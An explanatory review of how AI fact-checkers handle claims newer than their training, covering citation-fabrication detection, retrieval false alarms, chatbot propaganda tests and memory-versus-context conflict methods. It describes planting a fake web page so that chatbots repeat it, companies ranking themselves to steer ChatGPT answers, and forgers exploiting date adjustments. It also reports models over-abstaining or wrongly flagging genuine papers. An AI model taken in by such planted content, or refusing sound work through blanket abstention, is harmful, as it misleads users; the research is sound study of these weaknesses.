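Hu and colleagues also gave the profiles to larger models before they answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low reasoning setting, made errors on 23.9% of the questions with only the names and on 0.17% with the profiles. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning went from 37.2% to 3.4%. About 61% of Claude's errors with only the names occurred on questions where it had correctly answered two separate questions about the relevant facts, so many of the errors did not come from missing knowledge. Evidence in the prompt can therefore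 help a model use what it has already learned. But because the models had often learned these facts, the experiment provides little evidence about how they respond when a prompt contradicts outdated information from training.

### Lookups that made false alarms more common

In the citation test, lookups had the opposite of the effect a user would want. Kim and colleagues let some models run up to five lookups per reference, using either three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv) or bibtex-updater, a rule-based checker the researchers wrote. The table uses the main set of older papers and gives all figures in percent. The last column is calculated for a collection in which 2% of the references are fabricated.

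| System | Detection rate | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, no lookups | 78.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6, optional bibtex-updater | 99.0 | 43.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.1, no lookups | 83.7 | 41.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.1, three databases | 96.7 | 47.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.1, bibtex-updater result always in the prompt | 84.3 | 14.4 | 10.7 |
| Cascade of bibtex-updater and Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 3.7 | 35.3 |

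When Sonnet could look up references, it caught nearly every fabrication, but its false positive rate rose about 3.4-fold. By a rough estimate, it now flagged at least a third of the genuine papers it had accepted from memory. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned no match, although every database lacks some real papers.

A simple calculation shows why this rule is so harmful. Suppose each of three databases lacks a share $m$ of the genuine papers, and the gaps are independent. A rule that flags a paper when any database lacks it has an FPR of

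$$1-(1-m)^3,$$

while a rule that requires all three to lack it has an FPR of $m^3$. With $m=10\%$, the first rule wrongly flags 27.1% of genuine papers and the second 0.1%. Kim and colleagues recommend the stricter requirement, or flagging a reference whose details contradict a record that does exist. Where only one database has no match, they would send the reference to a person. When they recombined the results from three of their databases under fixed rules, they confirmed that this helped.

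GPT-5.1's FPR with bibtex-updater also seems to depend on how the lookup is used. The FPR was 47.0% when the model could choose whether to call the tool, and 14.4% when the tool ran on every reference and its result went into the prompt. The improvement was smaller on a second set of papers, where the FPR was about 26%.

The cascade limits the language model's role further. The rule-based tool first labels every reference verified, hallucinated or uncertain. Only the uncertain ones, about one in seven on this set, go to the model, which can make its own lookups. The model reached a verdict on roughly half of those, and the researchers counted the rest as hallucinated. The choice of model made little difference in this setup. With Sonnet, the false positive rate was 3.7% and the detection rate was 99.0%. With GPT-5.1, the rates were 3.9% and 97.4%, even though GPT-5.1 alone had flagged 41.1%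 of genuine papers.

Kim and colleagues call the cascade's result an upper bound. They developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the errors in the test partly mirror the stages of the tool's checks. A different mix of errors could be harder for the tool. Sonnet's cascade had a somewhat higher false positive rate of 5.8% on the second set of papers. Even at a rate of 3.7%, about two of every three flags would be false alarms if 2% of references were fabricated.

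### Databases have a cutoff too

The cascade's figures come almost entirely from papers published in 2021–2023, which databases have had years to add. Kim and colleagues caution that retrieval may not help with recent papers, because databases also take time to add them.

The delay occurs because bibliographic records are created in stages. A conference may announce a paper months before its proceedings appear. The publisher then has to register the paper's details, and other databases have to copy them. CrossRef holds what publishers submit to it, and some papers never receive a DOI. In the benchmark, only 46% of the genuine records had one. A new paper can therefore be missing from every database the checker consults, even though it is real and already public.

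Sometimes the lookup finds an older version of a paper instead of the cited one, such as a preprint with a different title, year or list of authors. The mismatch looks like a contradiction to the checker, which is a stronger reason to flag the paper than a missing record would be.

Requiring several databases to agree helps less in this situation. If each of three databases lacks half of the new papers, the FPR is 87.5% under the any-miss rule, which flags a paper missing from any database, and 12.5% under the all-miss rule, which flags only papers missing from all three. The 12.5% is probably too low, because a publisher's delay affects every database that relies on the publisher's record. In the worst case, all three lack the same papers and the FPR is 50% under either rule. The model also treated new papers as the most suspect before it could search, so a missing record would seem to confirm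 that judgment.

News has the same problem on a shorter timescale. Minutes after an event, a search may return only pages from before it happened. A checker that treats the lack of coverage as evidence against the event will mark a true report of it as false.

### A hot dog champion and other planted facts

A checker that always accepted what it found would avoid many of these errors but would be easy to fool. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, demonstrated this with an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a made-up contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts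 warn* points out that such tools may rely on a single source.

No model had learned anything about this claim, and the only page on the subject supported it. A model relying on memory would have had little reason to doubt it, except that the contest sounded silly. Companies exploit the same weakness. Germain cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product of some kind drew on a blog post where a company ranked itself first.

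Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's invented title by publishing an article about a later contest, also invented, that named her the winner. An AI tool (Germain could not recall which) still named him. He suspects that his claim had more pages behind it, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. A real change of champion could be missed in the same way if the old result had more coverage. This is one anecdote, and his explanation is a guess, but it suggests that a search engine can favor an established claim much as a model's training data does, and that a page debunking a claim may strengthen it.

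Several pages that agree may also share one origin, so a checker that counts pages can treat repetition as confirmation. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes how a feedback loop between a real company's fictional website and a search engine's unreliable AI answers briefly convinced him that he had missed something major in a story. The phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company matched those of a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and a doctor's office.

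### Chatbots against propaganda

Two larger tests give a more mixed picture. In a trial published in August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some errors persisted after the charity had published its own fact checks, so publishing a correct page did not guarantee that a chatbot would find or follow it. The total of 39 is not an error rate, and the questions concerned material that fact-checkers had picked out as misleading. Many questions also involved images, which are harder to check by searching for text.

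NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked, on average, about three-quarters of the false stories they were tested on, a better result than many researchers had feared. With NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, NPR wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the premise.

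The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page contained only false information. The rule was lenient to search engines because they could pass with a single accurate link, so the chatbots' advantage is more convincing. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries usually debunked the false story, but Bing's usually did not.

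The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them, so their better results probably came at least partly from how they used the pages. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer.

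Google disputes the method and argues that some "failed" answers gave useful context and that few people ask such questions. The test was also in English only, and the language of a query can affect the answer. NPR mentions a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favorably when asked in Chinese.

In June 2024, NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods in about a third of their answers, according to *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* (Sankaran, 2024). The NPR results can't be compared with this finding to measure progress, because NewsGuard used different stories and included prompts that openly asked for disinformation.

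Every question in the NPR test rested on a falsehood, so the test could not measure how often chatbots wrongly dispute true claims. A chatbot that disputed every surprising report would have passed.

NewsGuard had already investigated the propaganda stories, and a search could probably find published corrections for many of them, but nobody had corrected Germain's article about the hot dog contest when the chatbots first repeated it. The BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues may fall between these two cases. Its small invented premises were too new and too specific for anyone to have debunked, and they misled the chatbots much more often than the propaganda did.

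### When search repairs an error and when it adds one

Whether search improves a checker depends on how often its memory was wrong to begin with. Let $o$ be the share of claims that the checker would misjudge from memory, $r$ the chance that search corrects such a misjudgement, and $h$ the chance that search spoils a verdict that was right. The change in the share of correct verdicts is

$$\Delta = o\,r-(1-o)\,h.$$

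Suppose a checker working from memory misjudges 2% of claims about settled facts and half of recent claims, and search corrects 80% of these errors. For settled facts, search does more harm than good if it also makes more than about 1.6% of the correct verdicts wrong. For recent claims, that threshold is 80%.

Sonnet's results on the older genuine papers show that lookups can reduce accuracy. From memory, it wrongly flagged 12.7% of them. Even if lookups had corrected all of those errors, they would have made Sonnet worse overall by turning more than about 14.5% of its correct verdicts wrong, and they did this to at least a third. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the 2024–2025 papers, so the same lookups could have helped far more there, provided that the databases contained the papers.

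Search is therefore most likely to correct outdated knowledge when a change is well documented. For example, many newsrooms independently covered Burnham's appointment in dated reports, which a neutral query about the prime minister should find. If a model still answers "Starmer" with those reports in its prompt, more searching won't fix the problem.

The risk of replacing one error with another is highest when very few pages cover a claim. A checker that requires two independent sources would have rejected Germain's title, but it would also reject a true report published only by one local newspaper until another outlet confirmed it. A checker that requires only one source would accept both. Without information about the publisher, a checker may be unable to distinguish a genuine exclusive from a planted story.

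## Detector outputs that report the conflict and the date

A single suspicion score, such as 0.9, gives even less information than a search-based checker's "not supported" label. The score can be high because the claim contradicts the model's memory, contradicts a document, or is new to the model. Anyone acting on the score needs to know which, because outdated memory calls for a search, while with an unknown claim they may only need to wait.

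### Separate fields

A more useful output would report these findings separately. It would give the date the claim refers to and the checking model's training cutoff, preferably a measured one. It would also give the model's answer from memory and what the retrieved pages support, with each page's date. The table shows illustrative outputs for four claims checked in September 2026 by a model that finished training while Keir Starmer was prime minister.

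| Claim | Memory | Evidence | Report to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Andy Burnham is the British prime minister." | Contradicts it ("Starmer" in 10 of 10 samples) | Many independent reports since July 2026 support it | Probably true, and newer than the model |
| "Rome is the capital of France." | Contradicts it ("Paris" in 10 of 10 samples) | Reference works contradict it | False |
| "Thomas Germain won a hot dog contest in South Dakota." | No answer | One page supports it, written by Germain | Unconfirmed, no independent source |
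| "A burst pipe closed the village school today." | No answer | Nothing found | Unknown, check again later |

A detector that relied on memory could give all four claims the same high score. The fields don't show whether the last two claims are true, but they prevent a user from reading "unknown" as "false".

### Labelling the basis of a verdict

A checker can also label what its verdict rests on. Guo, Ye and colleagues collected such labels in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), which tested whether a briefing on common persuasion strategies helps people and models judge new claims. To find claims that GPT-4o-mini had little information on, they asked the model, whose training data ends in October 2023, about 20 news topics. They kept the eight that it placed after its cutoff and reported no reliable knowledge of, such as the Paris Olympics and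 the collapse of Baltimore's Key Bridge.

GPT-4o then wrote 800 false claims about these eight topics. For each claim, GPT-4o-mini gave a verdict, a confidence score out of 5, and one of four bases for the verdict.

| Basis | What it means | Claims | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | The model reports specific facts from training | 1 | – |
| General knowledge | It reports knowing enough about the topic to refute the claim | 370 | 4.36 |
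| Familiar pattern | The claim resembles a known conspiracy theory | 31 | – |
| No basis | It reports nothing reliable to go on | 398 | 2.31 |

A date after the cutoff evidently doesn't make every claim unknown to the model. Only 17% of the claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum had no basis, because conspiracy theories about the Forum are older than the model. For the Olympics and three other events, the share was 55–63%.

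The labels are the model's own reports, and nobody checked them against its training data, but they do carry some information. Guo and colleagues had the model rate the believability of 240 of the false claims and 40 true ones on a scale from 1 to 7 while role-playing as various US adults. It rated true claims 1.27 points above the false claims it had labelled "general knowledge", but only 0.28 points above those labelled "no basis". Part of this difference may come from the claims themselves, since a story about the Forum implanting microchips is easy for anyone to reject.

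The study's main gap on false alarms is that it labelled only false claims. A model might well have rejected a true report of Maduro's capture with high confidence, based on the "general knowledge" that foreign troops don't seize sitting presidents. The set also contains almost no claims that resemble correct updates. A model that learned that China has the most people would presumably give "recalled fact" as its basis for rejecting India, and only one of the 800 claims got that label. Such a label is most useful next to a date, because "recalled from data that ends in 2021" gives the reader a reason to check.

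An output should report a "familiar pattern" as a fact about style and keep it out of any estimate of truth. When the researchers taught Gemini 2.5 Flash about persuasion strategies, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its ratings of false claims did not fall, which halved the gap to 0.44. Adding a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false widened the gap to 1.96.

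### Letting old beliefs lose weight

When memory contradicts a claim, the contradiction should count for less as the model gets older, provided the fact is of a kind that changes. Suppose an office changes hands every four years on average, and that at its cutoff the model gave the holder's name a probability of $P_0 = 98\%$. If changes occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, the probability that this person still holds the office $t$ years later is

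$$P(t)=P_0\,e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda=\tfrac{1}{4}.$$

After eighteen months, the belief falls to $0.98\times e^{-0.375}\approx 67\%$, before the checker looks at any evidence. After four years, it falls to 36%. For a physical constant, $\lambda$ is practically zero, so the belief stays at 98%.

The formula assumes that a change is equally likely in every month. This is reasonable for resignations and deaths but poor for anything with a timetable. Confidence in a belief about who the US president is should barely fall over eighteen months without an inauguration, but it could fall by far more than the formula predicts over eighteen months that include one. When changes follow a known schedule, using that schedule is better than using an average rate. Otherwise someone has to estimate the rate from past changes, and the estimate depends on which changes they use, since prime ministers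 in one country may last twice as long as in another.

All possible successors share the 31 points that the old name loses. Suppose the checker assigns a tenth of the probability of a change to the person the claim names. That person starts at 3.3%, compared with 0.2% if the checker had left the old belief at 98%. One report that is 20 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false raises these figures to 40% and 4%. A second independent report, equally strong, raises them to 93% and 44%. Ageing the belief lets good evidence overturn the old fact sooner, though it doesn't establish the new one.

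### Reminding the model of its cutoff

A simpler approach is to tell the model that its knowledge has a cutoff date. In their test of bibliographic references, Kim and colleagues added a note to the end of the standard prompt telling the model to answer "uncertain" if the work might be newer than its training data or if it couldn't confidently recall the paper. The note ended with "Do not guess." They tried it on the 448 records from the 2024–2025 supplement and on 150 older ones. All figures are percentages.

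| Model | FPR on recent papers, standard → with note | "Uncertain" on recent records, with note | "Uncertain" on older records, standard → with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9 → 0.0 | 94.4 | 0.0 → 52.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9 → 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 → 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5 → 47.0 | 19.2 | 1.2 → 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6 → 9.7 | 48.9 | 3.3 → 8.7 |

The FPR here covers only the records on which a model gave a verdict, so the two zeros don't show that the problem was solved. Qwen3-235B judged only one of the 448 recent records. GPT-5.1 judged about 25, and many of those may have been fakes, since 21 of the supplement's fabricated records have dates still in the future and are easy to spot. Both models also stopped judging many of the older papers. The note hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses. Only Sonnet abstained mainly on recent records, where it should have.

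Kim and colleagues conclude that such reminders don't carry over from one model to another. The note itself may be partly responsible, because it required models to abstain on any paper they couldn't recall, whatever its date, and GPT-5.1 had recalled none of the 150 papers in the earlier recall probe. The note also omitted the model's cutoff and the current date, so each model had to guess both. A fairer test would supply both dates and offer "newer than my data" and "not recalled" as separate answers.

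### Better judgement or just silence

A lower FPR means little without the share of cases the detector decided and its detection rate. The invented counts below, for 100 genuine and 100 fabricated references, show how much the scoring method matters.

| Detector | Genuine: approved / flagged / uncertain | Fabricated: approved / flagged / uncertain | FPR, decided cases only | FPR, "uncertain" counted as a flag |
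|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 / 76 / 0 | 4 / 96 / 0 | 76% | 76% |
| Mostly silent | 5 / 0 / 95 | 0 / 5 / 95 | 0% | 95% |
| More discerning | 75 / 10 / 15 | 10 / 75 / 15 | 12% | 25% |

The silent detector scores best by the usual method but worst when every abstention counts as a flag. Kim and colleagues therefore report the share of records decided alongside scores that leave out abstentions, and recalculate those scores with abstentions counted as flags.

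A model that abstained on half its cases at random would have about the same FPR on the rest. Sonnet's FPR fell by nearly half, so it must have abstained disproportionately on genuine papers that it would otherwise have flagged. This suggests some discernment but doesn't prove it, because the researchers report no detection rates with the note. If Sonnet also abstained on most of the fabrications it used to catch, it only became more lenient. If it abstained equally often on genuine and fabricated records, it approved only 46% of the genuine recent papers.

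The earlier comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4 is easier to interpret, because more frequent "uncertain" answers can't explain the improvement. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged far fewer recent papers, yet none of its answers were "uncertain", compared with 2% for GPT-5.1.

### The size of a conflict doesn't show who is wrong

Even with separate fields, a checker has to decide what to do when memory and a document disagree. AdaCAD, a method for generating answers, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the document, and pushes the answer further toward the document when they differ more. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ReDeEP also uses.

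This divergence is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of probabilities leaves it unchanged. If a model gives Verstappen 90% and Norris 10% from memory, and reading a correct article reverses the two figures, the divergence is 0.368 nats. If a fabricated article moved the model just as far toward Piastri, the divergence would also be 0.368 nats, so we can't use it alone to tell the correct update from the fabrication.

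Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested whether this matters in practice. Their benchmark, GRACE, uses questions with answers in Wikidata and varies only the facts supplied with each question. One version has the right facts, another lacks a necessary one, a third replaces the right facts with wrong ones, and a fourth contains both the right and the wrong facts. The model's answer without context is the same across all four versions, so differences in score come from the supplied facts.

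With Llama 3.1 8B, AdaCAD's divergence averaged 0.069 higher when the facts in the context were wrong than when they were right, so it gave some sign of a bad context. But among the wrong contexts, it averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when that answer was also wrong, a difference within the margin of error. In the 267 cases where the model could answer correctly by itself but received wrong facts, a plain prompt led to a wrong answer 19.9% of the time and AdaCAD did so 69.7% of the time. With right facts, AdaCAD had the best score of any method tested, which is consistent with it amplifying the context whether or not the context is correct.

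### Setting a prior on the context

Pham Van and Tran write the decision as a sum of two terms. For a conflict in which at most one source is right, and evidence $E$,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{context right}\mid E)}{P(\text{memory right}\mid E)} = \log\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_m} + \log\frac{P(E\mid\text{context right})}{P(E\mid\text{memory right})},$$

where $\rho_c$ and $\rho_m$ are the shares of such conflicts in which the context and the memory are right. If the only evidence is a divergence that is distributed the same way in both cases, the last term is zero. The decision then depends entirely on the prior, which a single question and document can't reveal.

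A rule that ignores the prior can do well only in some settings. Let $\pi$ be the share of contexts that are right. A fixed rule's expected score is

$$S(\pi)=\pi\,S(1)+(1-\pi)\,S(0),$$

a straight line between its score when every context is right and its score when every one is wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Llama with a plain prompt scored 55.7 with right facts and −19.1 with wrong ones. It would therefore score 37 if three-quarters of the contexts were right, and about zero if only a quarter were. A system that knows $\pi$ can change its behaviour between these settings, so at its best it does at least as well as any fixed rule.

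Their system first has the model write down what it knows about the supplied facts, in six separate runs, and estimates how reliable each note is. The model then reads the context with the notes and reports what the context says, what it knows itself and how the two relate. This is close to the separated output proposed above. A small classifier next assigns each candidate answer a probability $P$. Since its training data had right contexts a quarter of the time ($\pi_0=0.25$), it adjusts answers that come from the context to the prior $\pi$ that the user sets:

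$$\text{logit}\,P' = \text{logit}\,P+\text{logit}\,\pi-\text{logit}\,\pi_0, \qquad \text{logit}\,p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the classifier gives "Norris", an answer taken from an article, a 40% probability of being correct. If the user states that 90% of articles are right, the odds rise 27-fold and the probability becomes 95%. If the user instead states 10%, the probability falls to 18%. The system gives its most probable answer if its probability exceeds 50% and otherwise abstains. "Piastri", taken from a fabricated article, would get the same adjustments.

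On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best competing methods. With Qwen and the correct prior, it led the best competitor by 26 points when a tenth of the contexts were right and by 21 points when half were. The lead disappeared as the share of correct contexts approached 100%, because following the context is then the best rule.

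The results outside GRACE are weaker. On ClashEval, a test in which 89% of the documents contain altered facts, the method scored −29.1 with Llama. That beat several competitors, but a method that ignores the document did better, at −9.5. The classifier had learned from database facts and was overconfident on ordinary passages, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

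The system may also give too much weight to outdated notes, because it treats a note that appears in all six runs as more reliable, and a model that finished training under Starmer would probably name him in all six. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, while a plain prompt with the documents scored 11.4. Raising the prior on the context to 99% recovered most of that loss. The date adjustment could help by lowering the weight of notes about things that change, but Pham Van and Tran's system doesn't include it.

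### Signals for the model, and training on dates

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, also report separate signals, but feed them back to the model that writes the answer. Their system, TCR, scores whether a text is on the right topic, whether it is factually consistent, and how well the model could answer without help. TCR treats a low consistency score on a matching topic as a conflict. On their own set of 5,000 Wikidata facts, it detected conflicts with an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.779 for a prompt. Its conflict scores also correlated fairly well with human judgements (0.69), which suggests that people could understand them.

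Using the third signal to choose between memory and the retrieved text causes problems. Models replaced their own answer with the retrieved one about 42% of the time when this signal was low and 4% when it was high. Based on this, Ye and colleagues favor memory whenever the signal exceeds 0.7, so a model that confidently names Starmer would disregard a correct article about Burnham. They also report that bad contexts mislead TCR less often, but their table appears to show the opposite. With Llama 3 8B on one dataset, the measure of such errors, marked in the table as better when lower, is 61.9 for TCR and 19.5 for plain prompting. In an independent test on GRACE by Pham Van and Tran, TCR scored 17.0, below the 27.5 of a plain prompt.

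Training a model to respect dates addresses a different weakness. A model asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 may mention Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this leakage in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*. GPT-5.4 leaked the outcome in 50% of questions when the stated date was one day before the event and in 7% when it was thirty days before.

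Their training method uses a stronger model to criticise candidate answers by naming any facts that came after the stated date and judging whether the answer is admissible. A smaller model learns to write such criticisms, then answers questions directly. This lowered average leakage for Qwen2.5-7B from 77% to under 1%, compared with 36% when the model was trained on correct example answers. However, a refusal or a wrong guess also counts as no leakage. The results for Wikipedia-style descriptions are more convincing because leakage fell from 22% to 14% while the accuracy of the claims rose from 62% to 66%.

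This training teaches a model to hold back facts it has learned. To handle a correct update, a model must allow for later facts it has not learned, and practice with earlier dates will not teach it Burnham's name. The skill may still help a checker attach dates to verdicts, so that it could call "Starmer is prime minister" true for June 2026 and false for September. When Ding and colleagues replaced the criticism of dates with a general criticism of factual errors, leakage in the descriptions rose back to 22%. Checking whether something is true and checking when it was true seem to be separate skills, which is another reason to report them in separate fields.

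In their prompt experiments, explicit limits on what the model may use worked better than "Assume today is" followed by a date, and limits placed before the question worked better than limits placed after it. Kim and colleagues put their reminder at the end. It is unknown whether moving it would help, because the reminder concerned papers newer than the model's data, not older dates.

### What the extra information costs

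Reporting uncertainty honestly creates more work for people. Suppose the author from the citation test submits forty genuine references, half of them recent. By the rates in the table above, GPT-5.1 would wrongly flag about 23 of them with the standard prompt. With the cutoff note, it would return about 29 as "uncertain", and Sonnet would return about 12. The author is no longer accused of inventing papers, but with GPT-5.1 someone has to look up most of the list. If an organiser treats "uncertain" as a mild accusation, the author is still under suspicion.

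The added detail may also help readers less than expected. Guo and colleagues gave 749 people the same kinds of briefing as the models, and the full version didn't significantly improve their average ability to separate true claims from false ones. More people dropped out when the briefing was long (15% compared with 8%). A short verdict with the reasons one click away may work better than a row of fields.

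Someone also has to set the priors. An operator could check a sample of retrieved documents by hand and use the share that are correct. But that share will differ between a court database and the open web, and between settled subjects and breaking news, so one number for a whole service is probably too coarse. On ClashEval, Pham Van and Tran fixed a prior of 25% in advance, but the true share was about 11%. Setting the prior also gives the operator power over which claims pass. A company that assigns 99% to its own web pages has in effect set the checker to accept the claims on them.

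A forger can exploit the date adjustment by claiming that something happened last week. In the earlier example, ageing the old belief raised the probability of a named successor from 0.2% to 3.3% before the checker saw any evidence. A made-up successor would gain just as much if the checker gave both names the same share. A checker can limit this by using the date to lower its confidence in the old answer and requiring independent evidence before it accepts any new one. Where possible, it should also take a page's date from an archive or a search engine's first record of the page, since whoever writes a page can put any date on it.
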